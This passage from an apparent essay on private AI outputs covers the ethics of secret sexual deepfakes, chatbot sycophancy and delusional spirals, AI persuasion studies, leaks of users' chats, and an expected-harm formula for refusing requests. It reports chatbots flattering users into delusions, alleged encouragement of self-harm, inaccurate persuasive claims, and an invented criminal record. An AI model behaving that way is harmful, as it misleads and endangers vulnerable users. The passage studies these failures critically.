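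Kirkpatrick tries to fill this gap by pointing to "bare wrongs", which violate someone's rights without making her worse off in any other way. A trespasser who walks through your house and disturbs nothing still wrongs you, and so does someone who secretly breaks a promise not to photograph you. Kirkpatrick argues that these acts are wrong because people have an interest in authority itself, in deciding what others may do with their property or their image.

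Kirkpatrick's main analogy is a forged cheque. A man owes his friend £50 and means to pay. Before he can, the friend steals his chequebook, forges the man's signature on a cheque for £50 and cashes it. The friend has taken only what he was owed, but he has usurped the man's right to authorise the payment. In the same way, he argues, Ben uses data about Anna's face to make her appear to perform an act she never chose. A watermark would not make this permissible, since admitting to a forgery does not make the forgery permissible.

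Part of this argument seems to apply only if other people see the video. Kirkpatrick bases Anna's authority on her interest in being the only author of actions that people attribute to her, and he stresses how people present themselves in public. But Ben knows the video is fake, and nobody else will see it, so nobody will attribute its actions to her. Kirkpatrick answers that making the video is what wrongs Anna, because it exists outside Ben's mind and uses her identity without permission. He admits that some readers will still see it as a high-tech fantasy, and calls this disagreement an "intuition stalemate". His account is unlikely to persuade those readers, though it does explain the intuition to readers who share it.

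If Benn or Kirkpatrick is right, a harm threshold is not enough to determine what Ben may do. Under Öhman's conditions the expected harm to Anna is zero, so no harm threshold would forbid the video. A rule-maker who wants to forbid it has to protect rights over one's likeness separately, or count every violation of a right as a harm. A moral wrong also doesn't automatically justify punishment. Breaking a promise to a friend is wrong, but it is usually not a matter for the police. Still, some recent criminal laws cover making such images. Öhman's conditions also seldom hold in real life, because a file can leak.

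### Changing one feature at a time

The accounts are easier to compare if Anna's lack of consent and Ben's secrecy stay the same while the medium changes. Some entries below apply an author's reasoning to a case the author did not discuss.

| Account | Fantasy | Pencil sketch | Photomontage | Photorealistic AI video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Öhman | Normally permissible | Depends on the social role of such drawings | Depends on the social role of such montages | Permissible in isolation, wrong as a practice |
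| Story and Jenkins | Not inherently wrong | Not inherently wrong | Not inherently wrong | Troubling, but perhaps not inherently wrong |
| Benn | No image, so no consent needed | Probably needs consent if people could recognise her | Needs consent | Needs consent |
| Kirkpatrick | Permissible | Permissible | Unclear | Wrong |

Öhman discusses a man who draws realistic pornographic pictures of women he has seen that day and then destroys them. Öhman doubts that men commonly use such drawings to oppress women, but says that in another society they might. His verdict on the same sketch could therefore change depending on how other men use such drawings.

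Kirkpatrick sees a drawing as an artist's interpretation of a person, produced by the artist's own skill, whereas he sees an AI system as processing the person's features to simulate their presence. He applies this distinction to a realistic oil painting of a celebrity. The distinction is harder to defend when the results look alike. If a gifted painter produced an image indistinguishable from a frame of Ben's video, Anna might well object just as strongly, because she would probably care more about what the picture shows than about who or what made it.

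The photomontage is awkward for Kirkpatrick for another reason. Suppose Ben cuts Anna's face out of a printed photograph and glues it onto a page from a pornographic magazine. No algorithm has used her features, but Ben has used her actual photograph, so Benn's material connection applies directly. Benn's account gives less support to the idea that AI creates a new kind of wrong, since people could make montages with scissors long before AI existed.

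An interactive replica goes further than any of these. Young (2026), in *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, takes his examples from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, in which the engineer Barclay privately interacts with simulations of his colleagues, including a sexualised version of the ship's counsellor. Young argues that such a replica gives its user a relationship specific to the real person, who has no say in it. He proposes a presumptive right not to be simulated, which would not ban all depiction or modelling. A chatbot that answers in Anna's voice and manner could raise this problem even if it produced no picture of her.

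#### If she finds out

If Anna discovers the video, she may feel humiliated and afraid of Ben, which would plainly harm her. But Ben's act was the same whether or not she found out, so discovery makes the outcome worse without obviously turning a permissible act into a wrong one. The likelihood of discovery is what matters in advance. Someone might also argue that Anna is upset because Ben had already wronged her, just as people are upset to discover a betrayal because it was already a betrayal. This is suggestive, but Anna might also be horrified to read about Ben's fantasies in his diary, and most people would not conclude that the fantasies had wronged her.

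A secret image can affect Anna even if she never learns of it. In another *Star Trek* story that Young discusses, the engineer Geordi La Forge grows attached to a simulation of a colleague, Leah Brahms. When he later meets the real Brahms, he expects her to behave like the simulation. If Ben's video leads him to treat Anna with more familiarity or contempt at work, she suffers without knowing why. But an intense fantasy might do the same, so this effect alone does not solve the dilemma.

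#### If she agrees or refuses

Benn and Kirkpatrick would judge the case differently if Anna freely agreed to the video, because Ben would no longer be overriding her authority. Kirkpatrick notes, however, that Anna could still be harmed by a deepfake she had authorised. Anna's consent does less to answer Öhman's concern about the wider practice, because she cannot consent on behalf of women in general.

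The person must have agreed to this particular use. Posting a holiday video does not permit a stranger to make pornography from it, and Benn doubts that clicking "accept" on a website's terms counts as real consent. She also argues that nobody can consent to pornography on another person's behalf. Öhman leaves open the case of a spouse who has explicitly agreed to be the subject of a fantasy but not of a deepfake. For Benn, Ben wrongs Anna if she has not agreed, though an express refusal would make his disregard for her more blatant.

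Anna may not be the only person with a complaint, since Rini and Cohen point out that the performers whose bodies appear in face-swapped videos did not consent either. Story and Jenkins think that viewers identify people much more by face and voice than by body, so a performer's objection may be more about exploitation of her work than about being falsely portrayed.

### How people judge making and sharing

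Öhman admitted that he had no data for his claim that most people would condemn Ben's video. Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) have since studied related questions in *Violation of my body*, a survey of 315 people in the United States about AI-generated videos of themselves made without their consent. The survey used 18 short scenarios and covered five kinds of behaviour, including making, sharing and seeking out the videos. Respondents strongly opposed making them and opposed sharing them even more, especially if the videos were sexual. Some found seeking them out more acceptable.

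The publication Indicator reports that large majorities called both making and sharing a sexual fake "totally unacceptable", whether the scenario involved a stranger or an intimate partner. Answers varied somewhat with the intention behind the video. The leniency about seeking out fakes fits poorly with Öhman's account, because viewers create the demand that keeps the practice going. It might reflect a feeling that viewers are less responsible than makers.

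*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey, which YouGov conducted in May and June 2023 with 16,693 adults in ten countries, at least 1,600 in each. Respondents rated several behaviours from −2 ("definitely should not be a crime") to 2 ("definitely should be a crime"). They considered deepfake pornography harmful, although awareness of it was still limited. Men gave the behaviours lower ratings than women did, according to a summary by the campaign group Culture Reframed.

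In the same survey, 2.2% of respondents said they had been victims and 1.8% reported some form of perpetration. The first figure leaves out the victims in Öhman's case, because people cannot report a video they don't know about. Men were also more likely than women to report being victims, so self-reports may differ from what researchers find when they count videos online.

Dean Fido and colleagues compared private use and sharing more directly in 2022. According to Umbach and colleagues' summary, respondents judged sharing a deepfake more harmful than using it for one's own sexual gratification. Women saw more harm to victims than men did, and men were more likely to create such images. The first finding supports the one-threshold reading, on which private use is easier to tolerate because it does less harm, but it does not show that respondents thought private use harmless.

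In a 2021 study by Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace, respondents considered making and posting deepfake pornography highly harmful and deserving of punishment, even if it was labelled as fake. A label can stop viewers from believing that Anna took part, but it leaves her face in the scene. The result fits Kirkpatrick's view that deception is not the main problem. However, it is weak evidence about Ben's case, because the study asked about deepfakes posted online, where a labelled video can still humiliate the person it shows.

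Other research suggests that attitudes depend on the group and the purpose. Umbach and colleagues describe two studies with different results. Reddit users who discussed deepfakes generally favoured the technology regardless of its consequences, while people who used an open-source deepfake tool worried about consent and misuse. In two further studies, people judged deepfakes less harshly when they were entertaining or funny. *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography* (Le and Döring, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions started by perpetrators, victims and bystanders. Replies offered support and moral reflection, but some users played down the harm or were fascinated by the technology. People choose to post on such forums, so their views may be quite unlike those of someone who makes a video and tells nobody.

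None of these findings settles the dilemma. A survey cannot easily reproduce Öhman's conditions, because people who imagine a fake of themselves have, in a sense, already found out about it. They may also doubt that it would stay private, and so condemn the risk of a leak instead of the private act. Questions about criminalisation are an imperfect measure of moral judgement, since someone can think an act immoral and still not want it criminalised.

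Even a perfect survey would show only what people believe. Many people in 1950s Britain thought private homosexual acts were wrong, but the belief wasn't true just because many people held it. Survey answers are useful evidence about consent, though. If most people would object to a private sexual fake of themselves, Ben cannot reasonably assume that Anna wouldn't mind.

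## Harm that a private answer does without being shared

Ben's video is a puzzle because it has no clear effect on anyone except Ben, but many other private outputs do have clear effects. A user may harm himself after talking to a chatbot, follow its instructions to harm someone else, or come away believing something false, all without showing anyone the conversation.

### Harm to the requester

Long conversations with a chatbot have left some users convinced that they had uncovered a conspiracy, that the AI had become conscious or that their chats had divine significance. Researchers call this a delusional spiral. According to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases, and reports had linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths. This does not prove that chatbots caused the harm, since someone who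 is becoming psychotic may turn to a chatbot because of the illness. It is also unclear from these cases how common the problem is among the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots every week.

One suspected cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the paper's mathematical model, a sycophantic chatbot can strengthen a delusion without saying anything false, by mentioning only the facts that support it. Suppose ten true facts bear on whether a woman's neighbour is spying on her, and eight of them suggest he isn't. A chatbot that mentions only the other two leaves her more suspicious. Her next question reflects her suspicion, and the chatbot again picks facts that fit it. Forcing the chatbot to be factual reduced spiralling in the model but did not eliminate it, so a rule against false answers would not be enough.

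*DelusionEval* (2026) tests chatbots on 677 conversation histories built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. It finds that current chatbots still show behaviours associated with such spirals. Some models seem to handle these conversations better than others. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit that included two older OpenAI models, raters' notes describe GPT-4o claiming to be conscious and GPT-5 calming a user's more delusional impulses. But another note describes GPT-5 redirecting the user and reinforcing the delusion in the same sentence. Neither study measures how the chatbots' replies affect the people who read them.

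Lawsuits make much stronger claims about what happened to users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed against the company over two days in October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. Another concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, his father says ChatGPT led the boy to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

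Other plaintiffs say ChatGPT caused harm in different ways. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a suit by a woman's parents, who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive.

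These are allegations, and KQED reported on December 1, 2026, that the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The plaintiffs' claims are also hard to prove, because a transcript can show what the chatbot wrote but not what the person would have done without it.

The states also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent. Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, raise the same worry. Dependence is hard to fit into a harm threshold because no single message creates it. "I missed you" is harmless once, but a thousand such messages might keep a lonely man from seeing his friends. The provider would have to follow the whole relationship to notice this, which means more of the monitoring that defenders of private use object to.

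Mill would leave a competent adult free to harm himself. That principle does not cover a 15-year-old, and it is doubtful whether it covers someone who is delusional. A rule can also restrain the provider instead of the user. A law requiring OpenAI to stop its chatbot from encouraging delusions would still leave people free to hold them.

### Harm through what the requester does next

Someone who wants instructions for poisoning a relative has good reason to keep them to himself, because the police or the family might see them if he posted them. As a result, there may be no warning before the attack.

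Publishing instructions for an attack would reach more people than answering a private request, but most of those people never wanted the instructions. Someone who asks for them is much more likely to use them. Suppose one in a thousand private requesters would carry out an attack, compared with one in a million readers of a public post. Then a thousand private answers would lead to about one attack, the same as a post with a million readers.

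A user can act on a harmful answer without sharing it, so a promise to keep it private should not reassure a provider. The provider needs to consider how bad the act would be, how likely people who send such a request are to carry it out, and how much the answer adds to what they could find in a library. A general account of how nerve agents affect the body adds little, but a working method for making one could add a great deal. The eight states' complaints include unproven allegations that ChatGPT promoted or assisted violence.

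A requester can also do harm without meaning to. Suppose a chatbot invents a fraud conviction for a rental applicant, and the landlord turns him away, believing he is being careful. The landlord has no reason to publish the chatbot's answer and may avoid mentioning it out of tact, so the applicant may never learn why he lost the home.

### How far a conversation can change someone's mind

In 2025 two large studies measured the effects of a chatbot trying to persuade people one at a time. The researchers assigned people to conversations at random, so these experiments are better evidence of cause than the reported cases of delusion.

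*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science*, reported three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The models argued for positions on 707 issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

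Conversation persuaded people more than a text that anyone could have posted. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 shifted readers' views by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted views by 3.6 points more than the message did. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also found that training a model with ten times more computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence worked better than simply telling it to be persuasive (10.6 points against 8.3). Extra training for persuasion also helped, making a small open-weight model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Someone could therefore run a highly persuasive chatbot without any provider's safeguards.

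Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Automated fact-checking rated 81% of their claims as accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had started out disagreeing. They also estimated that about 30% of the claims made with that combination would be inaccurate.

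The false claims do not seem to have persuaded people more than the true ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones.

The other study, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, took place around real elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election, and they knew it would try to persuade them. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland,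 with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that about a third of the effect on American voters remained a month later. The chatbots were instructed to stick to facts, and most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims. Vargiu and Nai caution that outside an experiment people see many competing messages and can ignore a chatbot.

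A 2026 follow-up study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters with cash incentives. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The advantage disappeared when a model had to write at human speed and length, which suggests that it came from the amount of information the models provided. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

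AI conversations can also change what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures.

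All these results come from paid participants and chatbots instructed to persuade. An ordinary user who asks a factual question may get a much less one-sided answer. The experiments show what a private conversation can do if whoever controls the chatbot wants to change minds.

### Can privacy call for a stricter rule?

An opponent may deny a politician's false claim on television, a journalist may check it, and some viewers may know better. If a chatbot makes the same claim in a private conversation, the user has to notice the error alone. People seem to do this badly. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 comparison of AI with human persuaders, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

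If so, a false claim may do more harm to each person who hears it in private. The one-threshold reading, which applies the same harm limit everywhere, would then justify a stricter content rule for private answers than for public ones. Nobody else sees a private falsehood, so nobody else can complain about it, and the prospective tenant cannot respond to the accusation because he never hears it.

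The main reply is that a private answer reaches one adult who asked for it and can question the chatbot, search for other views or close the window, while a public post also reaches people who never asked. Private answers can also rebut false beliefs. In *Just the Facts* (2026), belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 11.6 points on average among people who discussed it with an AI system that supplied facts and counterarguments without being instructed to persuade. Some people may find it easier to admit a mistake in private.

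This reply works well for a historian who asks for propaganda and knows what she is getting. It is less convincing when someone asks a neutral question and receives a slanted answer, because he did not agree to be steered. It also assumes the user is an adult, and the states suing OpenAI are particularly concerned about children.

Telling users what a chatbot is for might partly solve the problem. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 1,500 participants, disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.8 points. Labelling it only as AI made no detectable difference. But in *Just the Facts*, an explicit warning that the AI would try to persuade participants did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. The subject may matter. The first experiment concerned policy issues, on which people can reasonably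 disagree, whereas evidence against a conspiracy theory may convince people even when they are on their guard.

The missing-rebuttal argument is therefore a better reason to regulate how a chatbot argues than to ban certain requests. A provider could make its chatbot mention the strongest opposing evidence unless the user has asked for a one-sided text. An opponent would supply that evidence in public, but in a private conversation the chatbot may be the only one that can.

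### Many private answers with the same error

Many people may also ask a chatbot the same question, so a mistake can mislead a large number of them even if each private answer reaches only one adult. Suppose 50 million people ask whether a postal vote must arrive by election day or only be posted by then. The chatbot is right 98% of the time, so one million people get the wrong answer. A television station makes the same mistake in front of one million viewers. In each case, 30% of the people who get the false answer, or 300,000, believe it. The station's on-air correction reaches 60% of its believers, but only 5% of the chatbot's believers happen to find out that it was wrong.

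| | Television broadcast | Private answers |
|---|---|---|
| People who get the false answer | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People who believe it | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Believers who learn the truth | 180,000 | 15,000 |
| People who still believe it | 120,000 | 285,000 |

These figures are invented, and the size of the gap depends on how many people a correction reaches. A rival channel can replay the broadcast and point out the mistake. The chatbot's wrong answers are in a million separate accounts, probably in different words, and no user knows about the others. A journalist who tests the chatbot by asking once has a 98% chance of getting the right answer.

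The errors add up because they come from the same model. If people asked their friends instead, some would get a deadline that was too early and others one that was too late. A chatbot with a consistent fault misleads everyone in the same direction. Similarly, a political lean too slight for any one user to notice might matter in a close election if it affected millions of conversations.

A provider has remedies that a television station lacks. It can fix the fault in one place, which improves every later answer, and it may be able to search its stored chats and write to the people who got the wrong answer. But it would have to search private conversations, and it would miss any it had already deleted. Nobody would have a list of the people who ran an open-weight model at home.

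The example also shows that a harm threshold can give the wrong result if a provider applies it to each answer separately. In total, 300,000 people end up believing the false answer, and some of them could lose their vote. But the risk from each answer is only six in a thousand, which may seem tolerable. For a common question, the provider should therefore estimate the combined harm of all its model's answers to that question.

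### What changes for the five test cases

The sexual deepfake and the politician's video are largely unaffected, because the requester already knows that they are fake and neither gives him advice.

The violent story also does little harm to most readers. It might be dangerous for someone who has told the chatbot that he is planning an attack or thinking of killing himself, but the provider would then be refusing because of what it knows about him, and the same story could be fine for someone else.

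For the nerve agent instructions, privacy is no reason for leniency, since an attacker would want to keep them secret anyway.

The false accusation changes most, because a chatbot can repeat the same error to many people separately. If ten landlords ask about the accused man and the chatbot tells each of them about the same invented conviction, all ten may turn him away even if none of them shares the answer.

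## How private outputs reach the public, and how to count that risk

The mayor's video and the sexual deepfake do most of their harm after other people see them, unlike the false accusation. To judge them while they are still private, a rule-maker has to estimate how likely they are to become public and how much damage they would do.

### How outputs get out

Some requesters post their outputs on purpose. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied a long-running thread on the message board 4chan where people make and trade fake sexual images of real people. They collected 282,154 comments from June to November 2025, including 119,418 with an image or video, but analysed only the text. Their software classed about 111,000 comments as sharing generated content and only 408 as reposting someone else's. The software misses some reposts and cannot detect copies that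 readers save and send elsewhere.

Other outputs spread because a trusted person forwards them. Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,003 people aged 9 to 17 in late 2025 for *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). Of those aged 13 to 17, 7% said that someone on a platform had shared a nude photo or video of another child with them. The question covers real pictures as well as fakes, so it is only indirect evidence about AI outputs. When asked specifically about deepfakes, 7% of the teenagers said they had seen a fake nude of another young person, and 13% were not sure. Someone who forwards such a picture may not know that it is fake.

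Providers can also leave private files exposed. In *Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images*, the security researcher Fowler (2025) describes an open database belonging to MagicEdit, an AI image tool. It held 1,099,985 images and videos, and nearly all of those he sampled were pornographic. Some were face swaps, and others appeared to be unaltered photographs of real people. Users who logged in saw only their own images, but anyone with a web browser could open everyone's. The company closed the database after Fowler reported it. He does not know how long it had been open or whether anyone else had found it.

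Fowler had made a similar discovery earlier in 2025 at GenNomis, a South Korean image generator. According to his account in the AI Incident Database, the exposed database held 93,485 images and data files, including logs that linked users' prompts to the resulting pictures. TechRadar's *Top Android AI photo and video editor* describes a larger exposure at an AI video app, with 8.27 million media files, about 2 million of them users' own private photos and videos. None of these cases proves that anyone stole the files, but doing so would not have required a password.

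A product's design can lead people to publish by accident. In April 2025, Meta released a standalone AI app with a public "Discover" feed of users' conversations. SiliconANGLE's *Users of new Meta AI app unknowingly make chatbot logs public* (2025) reported that by June the feed included home addresses and details of court cases. A reporter for 404 Media could link almost all of the revealing chats to real people, because users logged in with their Instagram or Facebook accounts. Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), a petition with more than 10,000 signatures, blamed unclear design and said Meta had briefly added a compulsory warning screen.

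Search engines exposed other conversations that summer. ChatGPT users could share a chat through a link and tick a box, which carried a warning, to let search engines find it. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, reports that Google indexed over 4,500 of these chats, some of them highly personal. OpenAI withdrew the feature. Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, gave no such warning. When a user pressed "share", perhaps to email a chat to himself, Grok published the link on its website, and search engines indexed more than 370,000 conversations. These counts don't show whether the warning worked, because nobody knows how many chats each company's users shared. One of the Grok chats explained how to make an illegal drug, an answer that was already dangerous in private and was now available to everyone.

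Stored chats can also change hands when a company fails. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Character.AI chose a one-day-old company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, as the opening bidder for its app and user data. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million, and a judge made Character.AI reveal that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bidder.

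Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats, according to Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, reports over 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, and says the buyer would not have had to honour deletion requests. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the attorneys general also said the company had promised never to sell users' data.

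Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on December 2, the company says the buyer will keep the service running and chats will move with it so users keep their histories. Accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. The sale still needed court approval, and a hearing was set for December 7 and 8.

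Such a sale passes the chats to another company, not to the public, so by itself it does much less harm than a leak. However, it can change the chance of a later leak, since the auction's winner, which Character.AI's users did not choose, may have different staff, security and plans.

### What is known about how often it happens

These cases show that private outputs can reach the public, but not how often they do. To measure the rate, someone would also have to count the outputs that stayed private, and the people who made those have little reason to report them.

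Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) comes closest to counting this risk for fake nudes. It surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024, and 2% admitted making a fake nude of someone else. Their reasons included sexual curiosity, revenge and pressure from friends. One 18-year-old said she had been dared to, and someone who accepts a dare usually has to show the result.

That 2% was only 24 people, which is far too few to establish how often makers share. If 12 of them had shown their pictures to somebody, the true rate among all young makers could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. Some makers would also have hidden what they did, and those who keep their pictures secret may be the least likely to admit making them.

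Asking victims, by contrast, makes sharing look more common than it is, because victims don't know about the fakes that stayed secret. In the same survey, 35% of the 82 people who knew that someone had made a fake nude of them said they had reported the person to an app or platform where the person had shared it. This suggests that many of the fakes these victims knew about had reached a platform.

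### Private images made with public help

Forum studies have found that many people who make images alone learned how from a community. Medeiros and colleagues found that three-quarters of the requests for resources on 4chan were for tools to make images independently. Only 62 of 17,702 requests for others to make an image got a response, which gave people a reason to learn.

Teaching seems to have helped some users start making images. Among users with names, 71 began posting images during the study after first taking part in other ways. Before they did, 40 of them had exchanged messages with someone who shared tools or instructions. This doesn't prove that the teaching led them to make images, since the keenest users may also have looked for teachers. More than 95% of comments were anonymous, so these 71 people may not be typical.

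People also help each other publicly by sharing model files. A user can adapt an open-weight image model to one person's face in about 15 minutes by training a small add-on file on as few as 20 pictures. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model files for depicting identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 files analyzed more closely, 96% depicted women, and many descriptions hinted at sexual use. Some files depicted Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

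Suppose a thousand men who don't know Anna download a model file trained on her face. Each can make as many images of her as he likes, and each keeps them to himself. A rule that applies only when someone shares an image would not cover the file, even though the file made Anna a target.

Closed groups also blur the boundary between private and public. Medeiros and colleagues found experienced 4chan users moving their more extreme images to encrypted group chats, and one user said the law didn't technically cover sharing there. Such groups have an audience, but researchers cannot easily count the images shared in them.

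### The arithmetic of escape

Even without good data, a simple formula shows what a rule-maker needs to estimate. A provider should permit an output if

b > h + pH

Here b is the benefit of the output, h is the harm it does in private, p is the chance that it becomes public, and H is the additional harm if it does, with b, h and H in the same unit. The formula counts a unit of harm equally wherever it occurs, so it expresses the one-threshold reading. Someone who thinks privacy is worth some extra harm could give b a higher value for private use.

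Suppose 3% of the people who send a certain request intend to publish the output. Of the remaining 97%, 1% lose control of it through a leak or a disloyal friend, which adds 0.97%. The chance that the output becomes public is then about 4%. If the benefit is 1 and the output does no harm in private, the provider should permit it as long as H, the harm it would do in public, is below about 25, because the expected harm is then less than the benefit.

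These numbers are illustrative, and changing them moves the tipping point a long way.

| Assumptions | Chance of escape (p) | Value of H at which the rule tips |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 4% | 25 |
| Only 0.3% intend to publish | 1.3% | 77 |
| 30% intend to publish | 31% | 3.3 |
| The 1% risk of a leak recurs every year for ten years | 12% | 8 |
| Starting figures, with private harm of 0.5 | 4% | 13 |
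| Starting figures, with a benefit of 3 | 4% | 76 |

As the ten-year row shows, a risk that seems small in any one year adds up for as long as the file is stored. A provider that deletes outputs promptly can therefore justify permitting more of them.

For the violent story, H might be less than 1, in which case the provider should permit it even if publication is certain. If H is 10 for the mayor's video, a 4% chance of escape makes the expected harm 0.4, and the provider can allow it. If an election is near and 30% of requesters want to publish, the expected harm rises to about 3, and the provider should refuse. For the nerve agent instructions, h is greater than b even without counting the risk of escape.

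Suppose H is 100 for a sexual deepfake. The expected harm is then 4, well above the benefit, even if it does no harm in private. A provider can therefore refuse Ben's request without deciding whether a perfectly secret video would wrong Anna.

Any value for H is partly a guess, but the formula still shows which disagreements about H matter. At a 4% chance of escape, two people who put H at 60 and 200 should both refuse. If they put it at 15 and 35, they need to settle their disagreement before they can choose a rule.

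#### Publishers and leaks are different risks

The basic formula assigns the same harm to every escape. But someone who wants to hurt the mayor will choose the moment and the audience, whereas a leaked file may sit unnoticed among a million others. Suppose deliberate publication does 40 units of harm and a leak does 10. The 3% who publish then contribute 1.2 units and leaks contribute about 0.1, for a total expected harm of 1.3, so a provider should refuse an output with a benefit of 1.

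If a penalty for sharing deterred two-thirds of the would-be publishers, the total would fall to about 0.5 and the provider could permit the same output. A strict rule on distribution can therefore make a lax rule on generation safer. It would do little if most of the harm came from leaks, where the remedy is better security.

#### What refusal achieves

The formula also assumes that a refused request disappears, but some people will turn to an open-weight model instead. This matters most if harmful users are more persistent than harmless ones. For example, suppose 30 of 1,000 requesters intend to publish. If refusal makes 80% of the harmless requesters give up but only 20% of the would-be publishers, it denies the output to 776 harmless people and prevents only six deliberate publications and about eight leaks. Refusal is then worthwhile only if H is above about 57, instead of 25.

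This argument is weaker if making the output at home is hard or the result is much worse. It also gives a provider no reason to help with nerve agent instructions, because stopping even one attacker could prevent enormous harm.

#### When the requester is the victim

Many of the leaked chats mainly embarrassed the people who wrote them. If the man's murder story appeared in search results under his name, he might suffer more than anyone who read it. Mill would let a competent adult take that risk if he understood it, but many users of Meta's feed apparently didn't. Requiring a careless provider to store chats safely and explain clearly what its share button does would be a better way to protect him than refusing to write the story.

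### Why a promise of privacy carries little weight

A provider might try to lower p by asking requesters to tick a box confirming that an output is only for private use. In the starting example, 30 of every 1,000 requesters intend to publish. Suppose 10 of them admit it and 20 lie, while the other 970 requesters tick the box truthfully. Would-be publishers then make up 2% of those who tick it, instead of 3%. With leaks included, the chance of escape falls from about 4% to 3%, and the tipping point rises from 25 to 33. If all 30 lie, the chance of escape stays at about 4%.

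Even an honest requester may later change his mind, and he cannot promise anything on behalf of a thief or a future owner of the company. The box might still be useful as a warning, or as evidence that someone who later published the output had broken his word. But once the requester downloads the file, the provider will usually learn that it was made public only if somebody complains.

The provider's promises may be no more reliable. Fowler notes that MagicEdit's privacy policy said the app would not save images of real users' faces to the cloud, though he could not determine whether the company or a contractor ran the exposed database. If the attorneys general are right, Character.AI's users relied on a promise that did not survive bankruptcy. Running a model at home removes the risk from the provider but leaves the risks from the requester, his friends and anyone who gets into his computer.

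### Why spread is hard to reverse

After OpenAI withdrew its search option, it worked to remove the indexed chats from search engines, according to a company statement that Search Engine Land reproduces. But in *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed, Then Removed From Search, But Still Remain Online* (2025), the marketing firm Growtika counted more than 100,000 shared chats that the Internet Archive had already copied. This is far more than the 4,500 that Nolan reports from Google, partly because the Internet Archive and Google are different collections.

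Copies make an output much harder to remove, because someone can start spreading it again from a single surviving copy. If each attempt to remove a copy has a 90% chance of success, the chance of removing them all is about 35% with ten copies and about 0.5% with 50.

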